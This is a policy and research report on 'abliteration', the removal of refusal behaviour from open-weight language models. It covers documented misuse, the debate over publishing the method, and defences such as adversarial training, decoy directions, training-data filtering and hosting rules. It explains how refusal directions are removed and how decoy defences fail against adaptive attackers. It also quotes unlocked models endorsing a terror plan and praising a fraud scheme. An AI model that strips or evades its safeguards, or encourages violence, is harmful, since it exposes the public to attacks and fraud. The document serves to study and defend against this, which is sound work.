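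Openly criminal markets provide fewer examples. Among 16,106 listings from three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 that mention uncensored models. About 20 of these advertise applications such as WormGPT, whose seller claims it runs on GPT-J-6B, an early model that was never trained to refuse. In the rest, experienced users explain how to build a similar application at home instead of buying one.

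None of the models named here appears to be abliterated. MythoMax, the most common, runs behind 18 of the 52 web services. It came out in 2023, the year before Arditi and colleagues posted their method. GPT-J-6B is even older, and the Dolphin models comply because of fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found 98 uncensored models behind the services, but their main results don't include how many were abliterated, so some may be. The data end in July 2025, before Heretic made abliteration easy, and services may have switched since. Abliteration.ai now openly sells access to an abliterated model.

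### Demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives typed their own requests into uncensored models at a closed session run by NCITE. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report of the event. In research that NCITE shared with reporters there, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a national celebration in Washington, while an abliterated one produced a step-by-step plan. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

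Lawmakers at the session saw models comply with dangerous requests, but the session didn't test whether the answers were correct. A quick answer about a nuclear bomb isn't evidence that the plans would work, and the report has no mention of anyone checking them. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the requests.

The April session was still persuasive. Politico reported that it was open to all House members, while NCITE says it was for the 33 members of the committee, who then asked for a demonstration for all of Congress. NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations.

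Hunter worries that these models encourage users as well as inform them. At the second event, a congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from a model and then asked, "Should I do this?" The model answered, "Yes, you should."

Tech Against Terrorism had similar results, according to CBS News. Its researchers told an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they were terrorists and wanted to set up a fake charity. The model replied, "A clever and concerning plan!" and listed 20 tactics. It also gave advice on radicalising someone, whereas the original model suggested talking to a mental health professional.

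These are single answers to staged questions, so they don't show how often the models' output endorses violence, or whether such output changes what anyone does. Ordinary chatbots may pose some of the same danger, since parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves.

Hadley argues that small effects can add up over a long conversation. A model that gives no useful instructions might still correct a user's misunderstanding, overcome their hesitation or, if they are isolated, make them feel that someone takes their plan seriously. This is plausible, but testing it would require long conversations, and Hadley's pilot tests each used one question and one answer.

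### Claims, attempts and completed attacks

The House Committee on Homeland Security states in its introduction to Politico's report that extremists are "increasingly turning" to uncensored models. It gives no cases, but other organisations describe some. In the weakest cases, someone only says that they have used a model or want to. Evidence of an attempted crime would be stronger, and evidence of a completed crime would be the strongest.

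In NPR's best-known example, a user in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy a building in the United States. NPR's source, the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, includes details that weaken any link to abliteration. The tool was a platform called Uncensored AI, and the project did not identify the model behind it. The user also claimed that the paid version could explain how to make any explosive. When the project's researchers asked the free version for such instructions on 12 January 2026, it did not provide them.

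NPR's other example connects these models to crime more clearly. According to research by Schwartz's company, Alice, someone on a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic, a tool for making abliterated models. This is evidence only of intent, since it doesn't show that the person ran Heretic or called anyone. Still, fraud is the kind of misuse where an edited model would be most likely to work.

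GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes an Islamic State supporter who used an open-source AI tool to spread propaganda translated into English. The tool may not have been altered, however.

The completed attacks that investigators have linked to AI involve ordinary chatbots. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In the United States, the suspect in a fatal shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, also connects chatbots to deaths. But its summary is AI-generated, and it describes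 people getting past safety filters, which doesn't require editing a model.

Hadley's organisation has the longest list of cases. By July 2026, it had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got operational help from AI. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley warns about abliteration in his article but doesn't attribute any of these cases to an abliterated model.

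In October, CBS News reported that Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models and that every abliterated one failed. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models. This finding presumably excludes ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, since it would otherwise contradict the organisation's own list.

None of the cases here links an abliterated model to a completed attack or a documented attempt at one. A systematic search of court records might find an example, and the most recent plots may not have reached court yet.

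One likely reason is that plotters can often get what they want from an ordinary chatbot. In the pilot tests, 27 models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Falsely claiming to be a researcher takes less effort than finding, downloading and running an edited model.

Hadley also discusses a paper by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley accepts most of this but thinks it should increase concern about abliteration, because an edited model on a private computer has all those qualities and nobody can observe it.

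However, an ordinary chatbot is at least as cheap and simple to use as an edited model, and the recorded attacks are consistent with attackers preferring one. The edited model's main advantage is secrecy, which matters most to someone who knows that companies keep chat logs. More plotters will know this if prosecutors keep using those logs as evidence.

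## Would unlocked models have spread without the interpretability research?

Before publishing their method in April 2024, Arditi and colleagues discussed whether it was wise to give people a new way to remove safeguards. They decided that it was. Their reasons appear partly in the original post and paper, and partly in a later review by their supervisor, Neel Nanda. Put together, the argument has four steps:

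1. People could already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning.
2. Anyone who really wanted an unlocked model would therefore make one.
3. One person who uploads an unlocked model supplies everyone else.
4. A cheaper method therefore adds little risk.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* also noted that every chat model studied had a public base model with no safety training to remove, and concluded that publishing introduced no new risk. By June, Arditi and colleagues had weakened this claim. They granted in the full paper's ethics statement that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for unlocking open-weight models, though not enough to substantially change the risk of releasing them. Nobody had counted the people who could unlock a model with this method but not with earlier ones, so the size of the effect was unknown.

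### Uncensored models before 2024

The claim about fine-tuning was true. In 2023 Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a model fine-tuned on a dataset with the refusals removed. A model trained this way has little from which to learn to refuse, so nobody has to write harmful answers for it. In separate 2023 studies that the April post cites, Lermen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used harmful examples to train the refusals out of finished chat models.

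People had been publishing uncensored models, including MythoMax, for at least a year before the post.

But fine-tuning was cheap only for people who knew how to do it, and researchers ran both studies that had shown how little it cost. A hobbyist first had to learn how to train a model, and a poor training run can make a model worse at everything.

The argument from base models is weaker. Someone who wants a chat assistant would have to train a base model to act as one. Ablation keeps the developer's chat training, which may have cost far more than any hobbyist could spend, and removes mainly the refusals. The argument also fails when a developer releases only the chat model.

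### Was there demand for something easier?

In his review under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda recalled thinking that anyone who cared would simply fine-tune, and wrote, "I was wrong on that one". By then Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in the name, three of them with over 100,000 downloads. He guesses that ablation spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good libraries and tutorials for it.

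He still thinks that unlocked models would have been available either way and that the paper made no big difference to that. This may sound like a contradiction, but a little arithmetic shows how both could be true. Suppose $n$ people want an unlocked copy of some model, and each has a probability $p$ of making and uploading one. If they act independently, the chance that at least one copy appears is

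$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose also that 1,000 people want a copy of a popular model and 20 want a copy of an obscure one, and that an easier method raises $p$ from 1% to 10%:

| Model | Chance of a copy with the harder method | With the easier method |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, wanted by 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| Obscure, wanted by 20 | 18% | 88% |

The easier method hardly affects whether the popular model has an unlocked copy, although it raises the expected number of copies from 10 to 100. It makes a large difference to whether the obscure model has one. The numbers are invented, but they fit what happened to small Gemma models, one of which has at least 23 abliterated variants. Most of those variants probably added little for users who already had one that worked. Counting listings therefore exaggerates how much the method added, at least for popular models.

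Data from July 2025 give a rough limit on how much the 2024 result had increased the number of uncensored models by then. Lin and colleagues sorted 2,912 uncensored models by method, excluding compressed copies, and found that 548 were abliterated. If none of those 548 would have existed without the result, and all the others would have, the result added about 23% to the number of distinct uncensored models. Some of the 548 surely replaced fine-tuned models that someone would have made instead, which lowers the figure. But the 2,912 include models from before the result, so abliterated models made up a larger share of those released afterward, and some of the merged models may have been made partly from abliterated ones.

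The estimate also predates Heretic, and NCITE has since found more abliterated models than models unlocked in other ways. "Marginally" was a fair description for the first year or so, but it is harder to defend for 2026.

### Was ablation better than careful fine-tuning?

Commenters under the April post argued about this almost immediately. One doubted that people looking for the best way to remove refusals would choose ablation if they also tuned a fine-tuning run properly. The team replied that ablation might be a bit worse than fine-tuning in general but better for people short of memory or computing time, and that they wanted more benchmarks before claiming confidently that it used fewer resources.

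Finding a refusal direction takes less memory than ordinary full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, and stores that result and several other numbers for every weight. This takes around 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, before counting the activations. To find a refusal direction, a user only has to run the model, which takes about 16 gigabytes. But many hobbyists fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so the gap in practice is much smaller than eightfold.

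Other commenters disagreed with the sceptic, arguing that people would not have been so interested in an edited Llama 3 if fine-tuning were clearly better. Simon Lermen, who had worked on removing safeguards by fine-tuning, used ablation to unlock Llama 3 70B for a red-teaming project. His choice is better evidence than general enthusiasm because he could compare the two methods from experience. But he also had help from Arditi, which would make ablation easier for anyone.

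In the full paper's comparison, ablation damaged Llama-3 8B less than fine-tuning did, but the fine-tuning was a quick run without the careful tuning the sceptic had in mind.

The popularity that followed shows that many people wanted fewer refusals and found this an acceptable way to get them. Most users probably never compare two unlocked copies of the same model, so it doesn't show that the edited models are better than fine-tuned ones. It also doesn't show that these users would otherwise have gone without an unlocked model, because they chose among the tools that existed, and programmers had put a lot of work into making ablation simple. If the 2024 result had never appeared, some of that work might have gone into a program that fine-tunes a model just as automatically. Such a program would have needed more memory and a set of example answers, but neither is a serious obstacle to someone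 like Weidmann.

### How close were other researchers?

If Arditi and colleagues had not published their result, another group might have, and a dispute over credit gives some idea of how soon.

*Representation Engineering* is the 2023 paper from which hobbyist control vectors descend. Within days of the post, the researchers who wrote it complained that the new work was "exactly the same" as theirs. Arditi apologised for leaving the earlier paper out of the post and added a section on related work, but he denied that the new work duplicated it.

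By his account, the earlier group worked with a single model, Vicuna 13B, and found directions that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 90% accuracy. When they added jailbreaks to the harmful requests, the model stopped refusing but the accuracy stayed at 90%, so the directions tracked harm rather than refusal. The group then strengthened the harm signal to make the model refuse more often, which is the opposite of unlocking it.

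However, a demonstration notebook in the group's public code did get past a refusal. According to Arditi, it covered one prompt on one model, the paper didn't report the result, and his team hadn't known about the notebook.

Most of the other ideas behind refusal removal were also public. In an earlier post, Arditi's team had bypassed refusals in Llama 2 7B by subtracting a signal taken from certain attention heads. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues deleted the directions for gender and parts of speech at every layer of a model. Arditi wasn't sure that even the weight edit was new, and thought it was only a small step from deleting a direction while the model runs. Nanda considered it standard wisdom at the time that most concepts correspond to single directions.

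The remaining step was to combine these, which was less obvious than it looks now. Arditi's team had tried subtracting the refusal direction at particular layers, but couldn't consistently get past refusals while keeping the model coherent. Arditi tentatively suggested that some features, such as sentiment, vary by degree, so pushing them in either direction makes sense. Refusal seems to be either on or off, so removing the signal turns it off, while pushing it below zero puts the model in an unusual state.

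This suggests that withholding the paper would have delayed abliteration by months, or perhaps a year, but probably not much longer. That estimate could be too low, because the discovery may have depended on a few people trying the right thing. Plenty of people had the means to look for such an edit, since the *Representation Engineering* code had been public since October 2023 and vgel's library since January 2024. But the edit came from a team that had set out to study the circuit behind refusal and turned to this as a fallback.

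Publishing the finding without the weight edit would have achieved even less, because anyone who understands the finding can derive the edit with a few lines of algebra. Withholding the demonstration code might have delayed hobbyists by a few weeks, since FailSpy and Labonne had to write more usable versions anyway. Hobbyists have also moved beyond the original result. Heretic's default method no longer uses a refusal direction, although its developer might never have worked on the problem if abliteration hadn't come first.

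### What defenders gained

Arditi and colleagues hoped that showing how easily refusals can be removed would help developers decide whether to release more powerful models, and would encourage research on stronger safeguards. But this hope conflicts with their case for publishing. If it was already well known that a small fine-tuning run removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, another demonstration couldn't have taught developers very much.

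Nanda thinks the paper probably made people more aware of the problem, but doesn't know whether that changed anything. The spread of the models themselves also raised awareness. After NCITE's demonstration to lawmakers in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said he was frightened by "how readily available" such software was, WXXI News reports. He said it was on "kind of the black market", but much of it is on a public website.

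The gains for research are clearer. According to Nanda's review, the paper has over 400 citations and inspired at least some work inside all the leading AI laboratories, and for a time people often named it when he asked what had drawn them into the field. In one follow-up paper, researchers at Meta described a defence against the method.

One specific use is detecting an attack that adds a string of nonsense after a harmful request. Arditi suggested that a monitor could catch the request by looking for the refusal signal across the whole prompt. In these models, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the added string does not change the activations at the words of the request. The refusal signal is strong there and fades only later, near the point where the answer begins. A company that hosts a model could run such a monitor, but it would not cover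 copies on other people's computers.

Researchers have also used the same mathematics to reduce false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. They computed a separate direction for these refusals, and deleting it made them less common while preserving the model's safety and general ability. False refusals are the complaint many hobbyists start with, and this result shows that a developer could fix them without giving up the safeguard.

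Nanda concludes that the effect on research outweighs all the others. He supervised the paper, so he is not a neutral judge, and citations measure attention more than benefit. His conclusion also depends on how little harm unlocked models have caused so far, and would be harder to defend if one of them helped someone carry out a serious attack.

### Is an obedient model a problem?

One commenter under the April post objected to treating refusal as a safety matter. The commenter argued that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, or is at most misaligned with "corporate censorship policies". If that is right, there is no reason to regret the spread of thousands of more compliant models.

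Nanda replied that the project was mainly a test of whether interpretability could do something real, and that he didn't care whether a chatbot says rude words. But he thought later models, though not those of 2024, would be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, and he wanted companies that serve such models to be able to make them refuse. That is a good reason to study refusal in models that run on a company's servers, but it is little reassurance about open-weight models, whose users can remove any refusal mechanism the research finds.

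Other commenters described cases in which a well-behaved model has to refuse. An assistant that reads web pages may come across a hidden instruction to send its user's private data to a stranger. A system with real authority will sometimes receive orders from people who have no right to give them. In both cases the model refuses one person to serve another, so alignment must involve more than obeying whoever is typing. The earlier commenter's position is stronger for hobbyists who edit models at home, because they usually own the model and give it all its orders. Hidden instructions in web pages are still a danger to them, and the tests of edited models described in earlier sections didn't examine whether ablation makes a model easier to trick this way.

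The objection does change what is worth counting. An abliterated model that writes erotica for its owner adds to the supply of unlocked models but harms nobody. The harm from publishing the research depends on the frauds, attacks and other injuries that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and the number of models on Hugging Face is a poor measure of it.

Weidmann goes further and regards wide access as a good in itself. He told NPR, in an article republished by WXXI News, that AI is an information tool much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because people can use tools for anything. He said there is "too much power in AI", and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structure forever". He is working to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down.

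Weidmann has a point that making refusals hard to remove mostly stops people without money or expertise, since a government or a large company can pay someone to fine-tune a model. But he and the researchers can't both be entirely right. If unlocked models would have been just as available without ablation, Heretic did little to spread power. If Heretic gave many people something they couldn't otherwise have had, publishing the method made more than a marginal difference, for better and for worse.

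Weidmann's argument is also stronger for some requests than for others. Wide access to a model that will discuss politics frankly, or look for holes in a company's software, might well check the powerful. Wide access to instructions for making a virus seems unlikely to, because a private person's ability to cause an epidemic doesn't offset a government's. He doesn't make this distinction in his published remarks, and an edit that removes refusals in general removes them for both kinds of request.

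### What evidence would settle it?

The open question is how far ablation replaced fine-tuning and how far it led to unlocked models that nobody would have made or used otherwise. Hugging Face's records could answer much of it, because the two possibilities should leave different traces:

| Measure | If ablation mostly replaced fine-tuning | If it mostly added supply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of original models with at least one uncensored copy | Stays on its earlier trend | Rises, mainly among obscure models |
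| Time from a model's release to its first uncensored copy | Stays on its earlier trend | Falls |
| Downloads of uncensored copies, relative to the original | Stay on their earlier trend | Rise |
| New uncensored models made by fine-tuning | Fall | Continue at a similar rate |
| People who publish abliterated models | Used to publish fine-tuned ones | Are mostly new |

Downloads matter most here because, as the popular model in the earlier example shows, a hundred redundant copies add a lot to supply but change very little.

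Meta released Llama 3 only nine days before the post, so a simple comparison of the months before and after the post would be misleading. Any jump in uncensored models that spring could be due to people wanting to alter a popular new model by any means available. Quantised copies and changes in how makers name their models would add noise.

A better test would compare models that the tools began supporting at different times. Heretic, for example, did not broadly support models that take both images and text until version 1.2. If uncensored copies of those models then became more common, and their downloads rose faster than those for models Heretic already supported, the easier method probably added supply. If fine-tuned copies became rarer by about as much as abliterated ones became more common, the easier method mostly replaced fine-tuning.

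Records can't show what users would have done without an abliterated model, so researchers would also have to survey them. They might otherwise have used a fine-tuned copy, reworded their request to an ordinary chatbot, switched to a model that refuses less, or given up. Only those who would have given up gained access to something entirely new, and the effect on misuse depends on how many of them meant harm. Those who did are the least likely to answer a survey honestly, so the best evidence about them would be case files in which police recovered the model and the conversations and could see whether the person had first tried something else and failed.

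## Can developers, hosting sites or laws slow the spread?

Most users download a model that someone else has edited, so stopping them from editing models themselves achieves little if one skilled person can still upload an edited copy. Hosting sites can do the most about casual users, who take whatever a search turns up and lose interest if it turns up nothing. Determined individuals will spend days trying tools and following instructions, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is the only measure here that does much to stop them. An organised group can pay for computers, data and expertise, so none of the measures would stop a well-funded one for long.

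### Teaching a model to refuse without the usual signal

Ablation succeeds when a model's refusals all depend on one signal, called the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tried to make models learn to refuse without that signal by deleting it during safety training. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. While a model processed some of the harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction from its activations. Training gradually changes those activations, so they recomputed the direction every four steps.

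The table shows how often ablation then got harmful answers from each model:

| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After training with the direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The middle column shows results from training on the same requests without deleting anything. That training barely helped Llama, so the deletion must account for most of Llama's improvement. Scores on MMLU, the test of exam knowledge, changed by less than a point in all three models. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Mistral answered fell by 4 points, as it did after ordinary refusal training.

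The defence still had gaps on some prompts with added nonsense, which led the trained Llama to give less careful answers in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless requests used to compute the direction were too uniform, since they were all in standard English.

Another approach changes what the model writes when it refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful requests with longer answers, each consisting of a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and an ethical reason for it. They then applied ablation to the original models and to the retrained ones. These are the percentages of harmful requests refused:

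| Model | Original | Original, ablated | Retrained | Retrained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Ablation also did more damage to two of the retrained models than to the originals. The retrained Llama lost 4.6 points on MMLU, compared with 0.7 for the original, so an attacker got a model that was less capable and more likely to refuse requests.

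The refusal rates may overstate how well the defence works, however. A language model judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe, and it could have rated an answer safe when the refusal was gone but the bland overview remained. The tested models are also small, and the newest dates from 2024.

### Decoys

Both of these defences require retraining. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) instead edit the weights of a finished model, which takes about two minutes per attempt on one data-centre graphics card. They repurpose a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output, so that when a request looks harmful, these neurons add a large, meaningless signal at right angles to the refusal direction.

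Suppose a toy model has two numbers in its residual stream, and harmful and harmless requests differ by (2, 0) on average. If the decoy adds (0, 10) to harmful requests only, the measured difference becomes (2, 10). This vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the real refusal direction, so someone who deletes it mostly deletes the decoy.

On Llama-3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85% to 1.8%. They also held up fairly well against Heretic, whose most successful attempt out of 200 got harmful answers to 18% of requests, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. But when Muhamed and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows about the decoys and adapts, the success rate rose to 65%. The best retraining defence they tested did only slightly better, at 58%. Results against an attacker who doesn't adapt are therefore a poor guide to how long a defence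 would last once hobbyists had studied it.

The tests also assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy without the decoys. A developer can meet the second condition by adding decoys before the first release. It is too late for a hosting site to meet it for Llama 3, because many people have already downloaded the original.

Other results are weaker or harder to judge. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal by replacing it with random substitutes that later layers can still interpret. After ablation, the defended Llama-3 8B scored only about 2 points higher on refusals than the undefended one. Gemma-2 9B scored nearly 15 points higher, but the defence did more damage to its general ability. Young also cites evidence that defences built against fine-tuning largely failed against repeated ablation. *INSEP* (2026),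 which proposes another defence, lists the attacks each earlier paper tested against. These attacks differ, so the success rates above can't be used to rank the defences.

ARA, now the default in Heretic, could be harder to defend against because it doesn't start from a refusal direction. A defence that hides or imitates that direction may not affect it. Young recommends testing such defences against ARA before relying on them.

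If these defences work, they would stop people who run a tool once and give up when the model still refuses. That makes little difference for a popular model, because someone more persistent will probably succeed and upload the result, but an unlocked copy of an obscure model might never appear. An organised group could fine-tune the model instead.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these defences try to keep a model from complying with dangerous requests. Developers can also make the model less able to fulfil them by removing dangerous material from its training data. If someone then ablates its refusals, the model will comply but lack the information to help.

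O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons. One version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

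The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about hazardous biology, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of choosing from a list. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it.

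The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which a determined individual could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run such an attack could run it for longer, but they expect the shortage of good training text to be a larger obstacle. Their own datasets and questions, which also cover hazards besides biology, cost over $200,000 to produce. They guess that a similar collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Ablation is considerably easier because it needs only a few hundred requests, without answers.

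Filtering may also work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a biology article with one paragraph about a drug could lose only that paragraph. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. The effect of filtering grew with model size, though even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

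Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter medical text out of ordinary training and also periodically train the model in reverse on such text, adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to produce it. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's grasp of medical articles to that of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something that sounds similar, teaching their model false biology, and found no convincing benefit. The false texts sometimes improved the model's scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because it still learned the vocabulary from them.

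### What filtering costs, and what it misses

Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept their scores in biology and other sciences, but their answers to common health questions became about four times less relevant and coherent and were correct about a tenth as often. Medicine was only a stand-in, and no developer would want to remove all of it. But filtering a subject also affects people who have a legitimate reason to ask about it. A virologist who needs help with a pathogen will get a poor answer from a model whose training data had pathogens filtered out, and rewording the question will not help.

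Such a user can supply the missing knowledge, for example by letting the model search the web, but so can an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. That is reassuring if the document gives clear instructions, but much less so if the hard part is understanding it and correcting mistakes.

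Filtering also works badly against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compare their results with studies in which removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They argue that a fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime can emerge from almost anything. A developer can't filter out the ability to write a persuasive phone script without ruining the model. Filtering therefore protects against rare and difficult crimes, but not against fraud or against a model that encourages an isolated user, where most of the harm comes from the model agreeing with the user.

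Data filtering is harder to rely on for specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Fine-tuning on those viruses' genomes later improved some of the model's hazardous abilities. It is unclear how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. But many viral genomes are in public databases, so the shortage of training data that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on does not apply here.

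Most leading developers do some filtering of training data, according to Rathi and Radford, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers they examined had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering has to happen before the main training, so it can't affect models that people have already downloaded. It also works only if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it, since users can switch to a model trained on unfiltered data.

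### What Hugging Face can do

A simpler option is for hosting sites to stop distributing the edited models. Hugging Face's rules already give it grounds to do so. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a rule in its record *Hugging Face Content Policy* that people must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" of their uploads generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Someone who uploads a model that no longer refuses such requests has arguably increased that risk. The policy also restricts content that attempts to generate malicious code, and another quoted clause lets the site moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes.

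Hugging Face has done little. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that by November the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", and many were still there when he wrote. That count covers more labels than the May count of 6,000 abliterated models, so the two aren't comparable.

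Hugging Face has also been slow to enforce clearer rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, all in breach of the site's policy. The policy names consent as a core value, which rules out such models. That principle gives no guidance on a general chat model that answers everything, because nobody in particular is wronged until someone misuses it.

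ConductAtlas' *Provision record* lists "unranking" as a measure Hugging Face can take besides deleting a model. Unranking presumably makes a model's page harder to find, which would affect casual users most, since they rely on search and lists of popular models. A site could also affect most downloads by acting against only the few accounts that receive them, at least until other people uploaded the same files.

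If a hosting site removed these models, users would probably upload them elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models that depict real people, and gave their makers a short time to retrieve them. Users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord and moved the models to Hugging Face. 404 Media found them there two months later, as it reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban might have done more if both sites had acted together.

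Text models would be even harder to suppress because users can remake them. WXXI News reports that Weidmann plans to keep Heretic available even if platforms remove abliterated models. Anyone whose computer can run Heretic could recreate a similar model from the official version. To prevent this, a hosting site would also have to remove the original models, which it has no reason to do.

Removing ready-made copies would still stop people who have never heard of Heretic or whose computers can't run it. It would also stop novelists and researchers who want a copy for harmless purposes, and they may be the larger group.

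### Gates and licences

A milder measure is to ask people who they are before they download a model. Young did this with five edited versions of OLMo-2-32B, the only model in his study for which he had found no public abliterated copy. Downloaders need a Hugging Face account and must share their contact details with him, but approval is automatic. He acknowledges that this records who obtained the files but doesn't limit who can. The record might help an investigator, though Hugging Face doesn't check people's identities, and anyone who downloads the files could post them elsewhere without these requirements.

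Young withheld another five models altogether. These were edits of Google's Gemma-2-27B, whose terms forbid "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", and he wasn't sure he was allowed to distribute them. The terms stopped a university researcher from publishing models for other people to check, although Young found at least one abliterated copy of the same model already on Hugging Face.

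Licences tend to work on people who can be identified and have an employer and something to lose. To sue someone using an anonymous account, the developer would first have to find out who they are. Nearly half of the known services built on uncensored models already ignore licences that restrict commercial use.

Many developers have given up even this limited control. Google could object to an edited Gemma 2, but it released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to alter and redistribute the model. Eight of the ten models in Young's study, including Gemma-4-31B, have this licence. A ninth, from Mistral, has a licence that allows redistribution for research.

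### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training.

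Refusal ablation comes nowhere near that. If the original figure is unknown, the guidelines use a fixed substitute. For the most capable models, it is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, as a law firm explains in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For others, it is a third of $10^{23}$, the amount of training above which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose. The slowest method in Young's comparison took a median of 81 minutes per search on one data-centre graphics card. Such a card performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, so a typical search used at most

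$$81 \times 60 \times 10^{15} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Even the lower threshold is almost 7,000 times as high. The much heavier fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models wouldn't count either, since it involved only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

The threshold may not be the only test. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, calls it a rule of thumb and says the main question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expects to assess this case by case, and that few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold.

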